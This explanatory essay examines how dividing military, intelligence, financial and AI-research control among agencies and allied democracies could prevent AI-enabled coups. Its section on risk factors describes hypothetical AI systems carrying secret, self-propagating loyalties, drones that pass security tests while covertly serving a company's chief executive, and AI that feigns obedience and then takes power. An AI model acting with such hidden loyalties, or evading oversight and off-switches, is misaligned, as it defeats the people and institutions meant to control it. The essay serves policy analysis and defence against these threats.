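# Balance of power as a safeguard against AI-enabled domination: dividing control among agencies and allied states

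## What a balance of power is, and how AI could upset it

A balance of power is a distribution of capabilities in which no single actor can overpower the rest combined. Several writers on AI policy see it as protection against the danger that one leader, agency, company or country may use advanced AI to gain control over everyone else. They propose dividing military, intelligence, financial and research capabilities among several actors, within a state and among allied states, so that the others can stop anyone who tries.

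Rulers need other people to govern. Soldiers carry out orders, officials run ministries, workers produce goods and tax revenue, and any of them can refuse, stall, leak or strike. Even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and those supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader who displeases them. Democracies also rely on people's ability to refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

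The French jurist Montesquieu had already based a rule on this dependence in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He wrote that the executive's armies should be drawn from the people and share their spirit, so that the executive could not oppress them. He suggested two ways to get such an army. A state could enlist men of property for a year at a time. Or it could keep a standing army, as long as the legislature could disband it at will and the soldiers lived among everyone else, without separate camps or barracks.

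AI could do the work that rulers now need people to do. Forethought considers systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and cyber offence, and can control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. If such systems used computation as efficiently as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Forethought also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to operate in 2025 and could cost less than $1 an hour once manufacturers scale up production. A ruler with this workforce would not have to persuade anyone to cooperate. Strikes would be less effective because AI could replace the strikers, and the ruler could later discard even the people who had helped in the takeover.

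In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about autocracies. He writes that they can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI would remove that limit. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

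Automating part of an army might be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. The argument is less certain for robots than for software, since Forethought concedes that machines able to match people at every physical task still need significant technical progress. Officials and analysts would therefore be easier to replace than infantry, at least at first.

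### Two traditions of dividing power

Separation of powers is the division of government functions among bodies that can block one another. Montesquieu distinguished the power to make laws, the power to carry them out and the power to judge. He argued that a person or body that both makes the laws and carries them out can pass tyrannical laws in order to carry them out tyrannically. If the judge is also the legislator, he thought, nobody's life or liberty is safe from arbitrary control. He defined political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from believing oneself safe, which requires a government under which no one has to fear anyone else.

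Critics of the draft American constitution complained that it mixed legislative, executive and judicial powers. James Madison agreed that the accumulation of all three in the same hands, "whether of one, a few or many", was the very definition of tyranny. But in *The Federalist 47* (1788) he argued that the critics had misread Montesquieu, whose model was Britain, where the king could veto laws and appointed the judges. On Madison's reading, Montesquieu objected only to whoever held the whole of one power also holding the whole of another. Madison also found that none of the American states' constitutions kept the branches of government absolutely apart. In *The Federalist 48* (1788) he argued that separation cannot last in practice unless each branch has some constitutional control over the others. Giving every agency its own AI systems would therefore not separate powers in Madison's sense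 unless the agencies also had ways to stop one another.

Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788) describes how to make the departments of government block one another. Each department needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on the other departments for pay. Officeholders also need the constitutional means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and the provision for defence must match the danger of attack. He thought the legislature would inevitably predominate in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two branches and fortify the executive. Federalism added what he called a double security, because the people divide power between two levels of government and then among the departments within each level.

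Madison's system of checks and balances relies on people guarding their office because their own standing depends on it. Software that does an officeholder's job has no standing to protect, though someone could design it to behave as if it did.

No constitution enforces a division of power between states. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz described international politics as anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states, and as a realm of self-help, in which each state must provide for its own security. He argued that nuclear weapons decisively changed how some states protect themselves but did not change that structure. He did consider a fall in the number of great powers to two or one a significant change. With fewer great powers, a threatened state has fewer potential allies.

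AI might resemble nuclear weapons, a new tool within an old structure, or it might give one state a decisive lead, large enough to overpower all others. Amodei takes the second possibility seriously. He argues that defenders' own drones and cyber tools will work only if they are backed by comparably powerful AI, so the success of countermeasures depends on the balance of power in AI itself.

He also sees a limit to what that balance could achieve. Even if several powers held strong AI and none could defeat the others, each might still repress its own population. Citizens therefore need some division of power at home as well, though that gives little protection against a foreign state with a decisive lead. These two limits are the main reason for combining the two traditions.

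Both work only if several actors have comparable means, separate interests, and the ability to see a threat and respond in time. Two agencies that answer to one patron are in effect a single actor. Montesquieu insisted that the legislature be able to examine how the executive had carried out its laws, even though he denied it the power to halt the executive. Military build-ups have mostly been easy to notice, because raising a large force takes many people a long time. Forethought expects AI-run design and manufacturing to make a build-up faster and easier to hide.

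### Three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. According to Forethought, singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access would make such a coup more likely.

AI systems have singular loyalty when they openly obey one leader above laws and institutions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a state threatened by a rival rushes to replace its soldiers with robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out illegal orders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, a crisis leaves less time for scrutiny, and correct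 behaviour is hard to specify. For example, it is unclear what a military AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what is legal.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one actor while appearing to serve its institution. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of its engineers with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually the military uses the company's technology to run its drones. The drones pass every security test and follow the generals' orders until the chief executive gives a conflicting one. When Forethought's paper came out in April 2025, researchers had already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it, but the deception was basic and easy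 to discover. The danger depends on the ability to hide loyalties exceeding the ability to detect them. Forethought does not claim this is inevitable, but it is concerned about auditors who have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its training data and the insides of its models.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use frontier AI, the most capable systems in existence at a given time, including unreleased ones. It can arise when rising costs or a government takeover reduce the number of organisations that develop frontier AI. It can also arise within an organisation, because companies have reason to withhold dangerous capabilities from the public and most of their staff, while an executive or a head of state may be able to demand unrestricted use. In Forethought's example, a company automates its research, then its whole workforce, and builds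 a vast base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones and uses it against key officials. This could happen even if the state's own forces had not adopted AI.

The factors also reinforce one another. Someone who controls openly obedient AI inside a company can use it to put secret loyalties into everything the company sells. A head of state with exclusive access to the best AI advisers can ask them how to get loyal systems into the army and whether the systems already there would support a coup.

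These invented scenarios help a reader check that each path is coherent, but they don't show how likely it is. The underlying argument is stronger than the scenarios because it assumes fairly little. It applies to democracies and autocracies, and to a world with several leading AI developers, although the risk is higher with one. It also applies if developers haven't learned to make AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, because a plotter could attempt a coup with systems that only appear obedient and lose power to them afterwards.

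### Four kinds of power

Armed force matters because it settles a contest when law and persuasion have failed. Replacing soldiers with machines removes people who might have changed sides.

Intelligence, here including surveillance and cyber operations, determines who learns of a threat in time. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who never said so openly.

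A government's sources of revenue affect whom it has to please. States funded by oil or minerals often become less accountable than states funded by their citizens' taxes, and Forethought suggests that revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if labour's share of income shrinks, most income will go to the owners of capital and land unless it is redistributed, and others will find it harder to regain influence by working.

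AI research shapes the systems that armies, intelligence services and treasuries will later use, and whom those systems obey. Forethought estimates that one project's AI could do more intellectual work on military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

Holding one kind of power helps an actor to capture the others. In another of Forethought's scenarios, only the president and a few other senior officials can use the best cyber tools, and the president uses them to disable some of the army's robots and imposes martial law with the rest. Force and money can also bring control over AI, since a government with enough force can seize the data centres on its territory and a company with enough money can buy up the chips its competitors need. So if a state splits its army among rival commanders but lets one office run its AI research, that office could use AI to bypass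 the commanders.

### Domination and its exercise

Domination is the standing ability to impose one's will on others unchecked, whether or not one uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit bases his theory of freedom on this idea, drawing on the republican tradition that runs from Rome through the English and American revolutions. He defines people as free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". A kindly master may go years without striking or commanding his slave, but the slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time. As Pettit writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), republicans therefore favoured dividing sovereignty among many bodies, so that none has absolute power. By the same reasoning, a president with a robot army loyal to no one else dominates the country even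 before giving the army an order.

The encyclopedia's current entry on republicanism explains that "arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, but philosophers disagree about what control requires. On one account, power is controlled when effective rules that everyone knows reliably constrain it. On another, the people subject to the power must themselves control it. Pettit illustrates this with a woman who gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice, however much she pleads. The friend can refuse her pleas, but he holds the key on her terms. On either account, whether a government with powerful AI dominates people depends on whether anyone can hold it to the terms on which it has that power.

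A long-standing objection is that this is a roundabout way of talking about security from interference, and that people lose nothing if their ruler is certain to leave them alone. Pettit replies that such people are lucky but still have a master, and that the remedy is to reduce his power, since improving his character would leave it intact. Someone who cares only about interference could accept a decisive AI lead held by a sufficiently benevolent actor, while on Pettit's view the lead itself is the harm. Even those who reject his theory have a reason for caution. Forethought warns that AI could keep a ruler in power indefinitely. Goodwill would then have to survive every change of mind and every succession, with nobody able to correct a failure.

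### The competing positions

Writers who share this worry disagree about whom to restrain. Forethought points to the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, including those in established democracies. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits this ranking is awkward for the head of an AI company to make. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to outmatch the autocracies, with firm limits on what those democracies may do at home.

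There are five main positions on how to prevent domination. The most direct is to divide control over AI and armed force among the institutions of a single state. A wider version is to share that control among allied states, so that a leader who captured one government would still face the others. Some people would rely on AI companies that remain independent enough to refuse a government's demands. Others support a centralised project, in which one organisation does all frontier AI development in a country or coalition. They argue that a single site is easier to protect from rival states and terrorists and can pool the available chips and data centres. The fifth position is deterrence, in which each rival state can threaten any other that approaches a decisive lead.

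These positions differ on two questions. The first is how often, in the past, constitutions, rival armed forces and alliances have kept power divided when someone was determined to concentrate it. The second is whether AI removes the conditions that this division depends on, for instance by letting a small early lead grow until nobody can catch up. People who think the record is good and the conditions will last have reason to spread AI capabilities widely, while those who expect one actor to pull ahead whatever the others do will care more about who that actor is and what can still constrain it from within.

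## Dividing control within one state

If AI does the work of soldiers and officials, power inside a state will stay divided only if people deliberately build that division into the AI systems and the rules for using them. One way to do this is to split control of government AI among agencies and branches. Anyone plotting to seize power would then have to capture several institutions at once, and the institutions not yet captured could use their own capable AI to detect the plot and resist it.

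The institutions don't all need the same capabilities. A court doesn't need its own drones if it can stop others from using theirs, and a legislature doesn't need spy satellites if it can find out what the intelligence agencies do with theirs. Each institution needs enough access to understand the others, and the power to block them without their being able to take that power away.

### Armed force

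Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so the limit for any one person has to be far below the size of the whole force. There are two ways to design the chain of command around this limit.

Under divided command, a different junior officer controls each small group of autonomous weapons. Generals could move a large force only by going through human subordinates, as they do now, and the subordinates could refuse. Governments have long used counterbalancing for a similar purpose, keeping several armed forces under separate commands so that none can seize the state alone. However, weapons whose officers must first coordinate may lose to weapons that act as one. The groups would also have to shrink as weapons improve, for example if a lieutenant's twenty drones came to match a battalion.

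Under joint approval, a large group of weapons can act in coordination, but only on orders that at least a set number of key-holders approve, which is called a threshold rule. Forethought would require more approvals for larger changes in strategic objectives, and suggests that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

Speed is the main difficulty with joint approval. *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2025), describes a hypothetical case in which American military AI detects an intrusion into the electricity grid within 30 milliseconds and cripples the attacker's networks within three minutes. An officer at Cyber Command hears about the operation shortly afterwards, and the president at breakfast. No committee could vote in that time, so the approvers would have to agree in advance on the objectives and limits within which the machines may act. Whoever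 drafts those standing orders would hold much of the real power.

A veto suits a court because it lets judges stop an operation but not command one. Forethought warns against training powerful AI systems to defer completely to a committee that interprets their rules, since the committee could then use them for its own coup. Judges with only a veto could not do this, but they could leave the country undefended in a war or help a plotter by halting the forces that oppose him, so even this power should not rest with one judge.

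Neither command design helps if the weapons secretly obey their manufacturer. Forethought therefore wants several independent suppliers, so that no single one could subvert enough weapons for a coup. The AI that designs and pilots the weapons must also come from several projects, because a company whose AI designed every factory's products could compromise them all. Using AI from several projects also helps against hackers, since weapons that share software can share vulnerabilities. This approach works only while several projects are about equally capable, and an army in an arms race may not want to buy from the second-best project.

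Forethought proposes that AI weapons have a remote off-switch, controlled by people, as a last resort. Engineers would hard-code the switch so that it works even if a weapon's neural network has learned the wrong behaviour. Enemies or plotters might target the switch, because triggering it could disarm loyal units. Requiring several people to press it together makes misuse harder, but they might take too long to stop a coup. One compromise is to give several officials their own switches, each of which disables only part of the force.

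Amodei worries that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes that these weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the courts could hold an off-switch, or developers could train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, or both. Training alone seems the weaker choice because it relies on the learned behaviour that a hard-coded switch is meant to bypass, and in a constitutional crisis it would leave the weapon to determine which authority is legitimate.

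Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, ideally by the police as well as the army. Forethought more tentatively considers a narrower ban, under which such weapons could act at home against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could confront an insurrection by people. Inspectors could check a ban on domestic use more easily than a general duty to obey the law, since they can see where a weapon is. The exception for invaders would tempt a leader to describe his opponents as foreign agents. Forethought wants many independent teams to test the weapons for cases like this before anyone deploys them.

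The United States, meanwhile, plans to put its scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, on 30 September 2026. Two officials who report directly to Hegseth issued a timetable on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

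Even with a single headquarters, orders could still pass through several commanders, because each armed service will also set up a component command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. But a commander who directs human drone operators today might in a few years direct weapons that need none, and Congress could require joint approval more easily in a new command's founding statute than it could impose it on an established command. The command does need a statute, but the two officials wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which gives Congress less leverage to set conditions.

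Congress can also set conditions in its annual defence authorisation bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the American military. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argued in October that the fiscal 2027 bill should include guardrails to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. By then the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) combines the defence provisions with intelligence and State Department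 bills. It was still a bill on 8 December, the date of that text, so any AI guardrails in it did not yet bind the Pentagon.

### Intelligence and domestic data

Surveillance used to need a large staff too. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video, in which 20 people with AI now do work that once took 2,000. As AI removes the practical limits on surveillance, legal limits matter more. American agencies can buy data that people have shared with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk for domestic surveillance and law enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to close this loophole.

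A state can also limit which questions each agency may ask its AI systems. Forethought suggests training a government's AI systems to follow only orders that match the official purpose of the institution using them, and never to serve the political interests of a person or party. A tax authority's system would refuse to compile a list of the opposition's donors, even if the minister in charge asked for one.

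Outsiders cannot enforce such limits on systems they cannot see. Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for AI whose decisions nobody can fully explain and which official secrecy hides from outsiders. Insiders have often broken this secrecy. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that insiders revealed the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. AI systems built to protect government secrets will not make such disclosures by default.

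Legislators and judges would therefore need a right of access. Forethought wants AI projects to tell the legislature what their systems can do, who is using them, for what, and with how much compute. It specifies that several representatives from every major party should be told, which is sensible because a leader's own party may prefer not to know. Lawfare lists more ambitious ideas for research. Government AI might alert Congress to abuses, send committees updates in real time, or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. Another AI system might audit the government's AI without revealing sensitive information. But automatic alerts would have to distinguish abuses from lawful secret operations, and foreign spies would want to tap any channel from the intelligence agencies to a committee.

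Courts also depend on the people who appear before them to contest the government's evidence. Amodei proposes that anyone facing regulatory or legal action should have AI at least as capable as any the government may use in that action. Lawfare notes that giving everybody the government's tools also gives them to people who would misuse them, but withholding the tools concentrates power in the state.

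### Money

A legislature can refuse to fund activities it cannot inspect. The US Constitution lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time, and in practice Congress approves the money annually. If it stopped, the troops would go unpaid. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft from November, covers a single fiscal year and sets a separate sum for each service's personnel, including about $56 billion for the Army and $43 billion for the Navy.

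Machines would weaken the legislature's power over funding because they draw no wages. They need maintenance, electricity and compute, but a government that already owned the robots and data centres could run them for some time after the legislature stopped paying. Congress would therefore have more influence before the purchase than after it. One question raised in Lawfare is whether Congress should, by default, have to approve each government AI system for particular functions. Renting AI from outside suppliers year by year might also preserve some of the influence that legislatures had through payrolls.

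A government AI project with its own revenue could escape the legislature's control. Forethought thinks advanced AI could generate trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. If the project sold its services and kept the proceeds, it could buy chips, factories and eventually weapons without the legislature's approval. A single agency would then have the same accountability problem as an oil state. One remedy is a law requiring the project to send all its income to the treasury and spend only what the legislature has approved.

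Ownership stakes in companies need similar treatment, since they can give a department influence, and perhaps income, outside its budget. A Senate defence panel wants an oversight board, mandatory briefings and guardrails on the Pentagon's direct investments in companies, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

Legislatures' control over spending has failed to restrain executives in emergencies. Rozenshtein recalls that during the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and spent money without Congress's authorisation, claiming inherent authority as commander-in-chief. A legislature trying to cut off funds for an AI project in a crisis would need treasury officials to refuse to release the money, but AI may be doing those officials' jobs by then.

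### AI research

A single unchecked research group could undo all the other divisions. Forethought's main remedy is separation of duties, in which different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI does most of the work. One team might prepare the training data, for example, while another runs the training and a third audits the result. Several people would review all the code. Immediately after training, the developers would compute a digital fingerprint of the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and store copies in several safe places. If anyone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that someone inserted during training, so the project would still need independent auditors.

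Some legitimate research looks suspicious. For example, a team that studies how to detect secret loyalties in AI models may need to create a model that has one. Forethought suggests that AI systems could help with such work only after several people approve it, or that the project could log the work and later compare it with the researcher's official duties. Experiments that use a lot of compute would need more approvals, because they are more likely to produce a dangerous model or a loyalty that nobody else can detect.

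Wide access to the finished systems gives terrorists and foreign adversaries more chances to obtain a dangerous capability, while giving access to a single actor makes a coup much easier. Withholding the capability from everyone is safe only if nobody can get round the guardrails, because anyone who did would be the only one who had it. Forethought therefore recommends different rules for different capabilities.

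| Capability | Who should have access | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research and production | Few users, and never a private company or a small group of officials acting alone | Executive and legislative bodies both oversee it, including factories that could switch to making weapons |
| Cyber operations | First those who secure AI projects, the military and other critical systems, then others | Several parties monitor even defensive use |
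| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and outside evaluators | No team or group of executives gets much better models or much more compute than everyone else |
| Strategy, forecasting and persuasion | The public where possible; otherwise staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Trusted outsiders get the same access as the head of state, or can at least monitor use |

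Equal access to a model does not guarantee equal capability. An opposition leader who has the same AI adviser as the president but only a thousandth of the compute to run it may get much worse advice, so rules on access have to cover compute as well.

### Independence and the number of keys

An invented example shows what such arrangements can achieve and what they depend on. Suppose that an order to a large group of autonomous weapons takes effect only if at least five of seven officials approve it, and that each official would back a coup with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the probability that five or more agree is

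21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.0047,

or about 0.5%. If one leader picked all seven and they act as one, the probability is 20%, the same as with a single key.

Real officials would probably fall in between. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the seven act as a bloc, and they otherwise decide independently, the risk is about 2.4%. The bloc accounts for two percentage points of that, and adding keys would not reduce those two points if the new key-holders also joined the bloc.

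If officials decide independently, requiring all seven approvals would cut the risk to about 1 in 78,000, but it would also block many legitimate orders. If each official would approve a justified order with probability 0.9, the order would pass 97% of the time under the five-of-seven rule and only 48% of the time under a unanimity rule. A leader can also more easily discard a rule that often blocks legitimate orders.

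Madison's advice about appointments and pay applies directly to the key-holders. They should also use AI advisers from different suppliers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup already has broad support. Seven officials who share an adviser could all be misled in the same way.

Dismissal is another threat to independence. Suppose the leader can sack anyone who refuses, and each replacement again has a 0.2 chance of backing the coup. The leader would need 18 dismissals on average to get five supporters. If every replacement were loyal, he would need fewer than four. The public might accept four dismissals as a reshuffle but would be alarmed by 18.

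### One president over every agency

In the United States, most of the likely key-holders work for the president. Under the unitary executive theory, all executive authority belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. Rozenshtein argues that the size of the government has always been the practical obstacle to this. Nearly three million employees make more decisions than one person could follow, and even a diligent president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. AI trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could predict his view on everything else, from wetland permits to rural broadband, and check every memo against it. Ten agencies with separate AI systems might then all carry out the president's wishes.

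He gives an early example from 2025, when the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email that pressed them to accept new conditions or resign. This suggests that leaders can already use AI to supervise staff, although sorting email is a much smaller task than running a government.

The Supreme Court has since strengthened the legal side of the objection. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, it ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot require the president to have good cause to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to impose this requirement. The majority reasoned that the Constitution vests executive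 power in a single president, so he must be able to remove anyone who wields it. The president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

The Court made an exception the same day in Trump v. Cook, upholding the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal by a 5–4 vote, according to Ballotpedia. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Court relied on the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI regulator or weapons board would not have. In her Slaughter dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

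These rulings make it easier to dismiss officials whose consent a president needs, but they don't remove the need for consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still break up an agency, require the Senate's consent to appointments, set a quorum, or demand a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. Some of these rules could make dismissals less useful to a president. Suppose a commission of seven needs five votes to approve anything, and an empty seat counts as a refusal. If the president dismisses three opponents, the commission can't approve anything until the Senate confirms a replacement. This protection works only where the president needs the body's approval to act. If the body's role is to object, he can dismiss its members and go ahead.

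Control over military command is harder to divide than control over regulation. Rozenshtein describes the courts as extremely deferential to presidents on military matters, so they might well reject a statute that let a judge veto orders in the field. Conditions on buying and deploying the weapons are probably legally safer, since Congress controls the money. The president could not dismiss judges or legislators who held keys, but giving them keys would raise the same constitutional doubts.

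There is also a democratic argument for the unitary theory. The president and vice-president are the only officials the entire nation elects, and voters lose influence if appointed officials can block what they voted for. Rozenshtein replies that bureaucratic friction and expert dissent may be what protects citizens from tyranny, though he also thinks government should use AI. The democratic argument seems strongest for ordinary policy and is much weaker for turning autonomous weapons on the public or retraining the army's AI, because a president who misused those powers could prevent the next election.

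### Leaders who remove the checks

A leader bent on seizing power could repeal the checks, ignore them or replace the people who operate them. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress should authorise the most capable AI systems before the executive deploys them, let emergency declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days, and create an inspector general for AI with access to classified systems. He acknowledges that a president could veto these laws or interpret them narrowly, that classification could hide the systems, and that human reviewers could approve decisions without scrutinising them. Lawfare cites recent mass firings of inspectors general. The Supreme Court has overruled a 91-year-old precedent that had protected independent commissions.

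Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its safeguards, but expects them to reduce the risk substantially. Some, such as the terms of service in a supplier's contract, can't be changed without another party's consent. Removing others would take information or influence away from powerful people, who could resist. Many leaders may also be opportunists, who would seize power if they easily could but wouldn't spend years dismantling obstacles. Forethought hopes that denying them an easy opportunity could prevent most attempts. This is plausible, but Forethought doesn't estimate how many leaders are opportunists, and the argument doesn't apply to patient ones.

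The checks can still delay a patient leader. If changing whom the army's weapons obey requires several teams to help retrain them, many people will learn of the change while they can still object. The checks have to be in place before the AI is, because a leader with enough obedient weapons can ignore the checks without repealing them.

### Shared control and blurred responsibility

When several bodies share control, each can blame the others for a failure. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, found evidence of this in a comparison of six AI systems from six countries:

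- Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom
- SlimmeCheck, a detector of welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which recommended military targets to Israeli forces in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in Xinjiang, China
- Sfera, a facial-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro

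The study traced each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current use, using audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots, official statements and journalism. At each stage it looked for features that help authoritarian practices, and it found some in democracies as well as autocracies.

Few institutions could veto or constrain the most centralised systems, in Xinjiang and Moscow. Russian law exempts law enforcement and security agencies from its restrictions on biometric data. By 2022, the authorities had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them.

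Flock Safety's network was the most fragmented and had different problems. Its cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and the businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens who buy them own the data. Informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws. Police officers must log a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague for audits to achieve much. Sania and colleagues concluded that because no one makes decisions for the whole network, no one is clearly responsible and the network is hard to dismantle.

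The Flock case is a fair warning against assuming that spreading AI tools among agencies creates a balance of power. In Flock's network, many parties can act and hardly any can stop the others. The case is therefore weaker evidence against threshold rules, which let nobody act until several parties agree. Agencies that kept separate databases but shared them freely would have the same problem as Flock, which they could avoid by requiring several named officials to approve any search across the databases.

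Lavender, an AI targeting system used by the Israeli military, is a more troubling case for joint approval. The military stated that analysts checked whether each target met the legal criteria, but investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite described analysts who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, although about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. An approver working at that pace can exercise very little judgement. Key-holders need enough time and information to refuse, and there should be a record of who approved what.

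The comparison cannot show whether dividing control does more harm than good, because Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation in English and left the study of features that restrain abuse to later research. Only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, is confirmed to have ended. The city let outside evaluators test it, the audits found bias, and city officials used their authority to shut it down.

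## Sharing control among allied states

Allied states could check a president who dismisses inspectors general or ignores courts, because he cannot dismiss a foreign government. If they shared control of advanced AI, a leader who had removed every check at home would still need something that other countries held, such as votes on what the AI may do, data centres or part of the key to the model weights.

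### Why several democracies might be safer than one

The most detailed plan of this kind is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them. Each member would fear losing power to the others, so it would demand checks and balances before joining. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, and although one country may elect a leader who does, the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this.

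Suppose each of nine leaders has a one-in-ten chance of wanting dictatorial power, independently of the rest. The probability that most of them want it is then about 0.09%, compared with 10% for a single leader. The true gap is probably smaller, because allied democracies go through the same crises and sometimes elect similar movements at the same time. The argument also assumes that the leaders have equal votes. If one country has more than half the votes, its leader can decide any majority vote alone.

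Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme possibility, that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government. Its developers would have to decide whom the AGI should ultimately obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might command systems that could run nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other states. The board could still give power away, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls this scenario speculative and says it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated AI progress is. If it did happen, having several governments on the board would matter a great deal, because if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

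Forethought prefers a board of democracies to a board of all countries, partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power to a global body. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. More debatably, it counts the people represented in powers of ten. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million citizens adds eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. The excluded billions could reasonably object to this choice of scale, since it makes excluding most of humanity seem negligible.

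### Amodei's democratic coalition

Amodei wants a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies to achieve "predominance in powerful AI" so that it could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression. He sees some urgency because each generation of AI can help build the next, extending the leader's advantage. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) likewise argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

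In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chip-making machines freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another with AI, and share intelligence gathered with it. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

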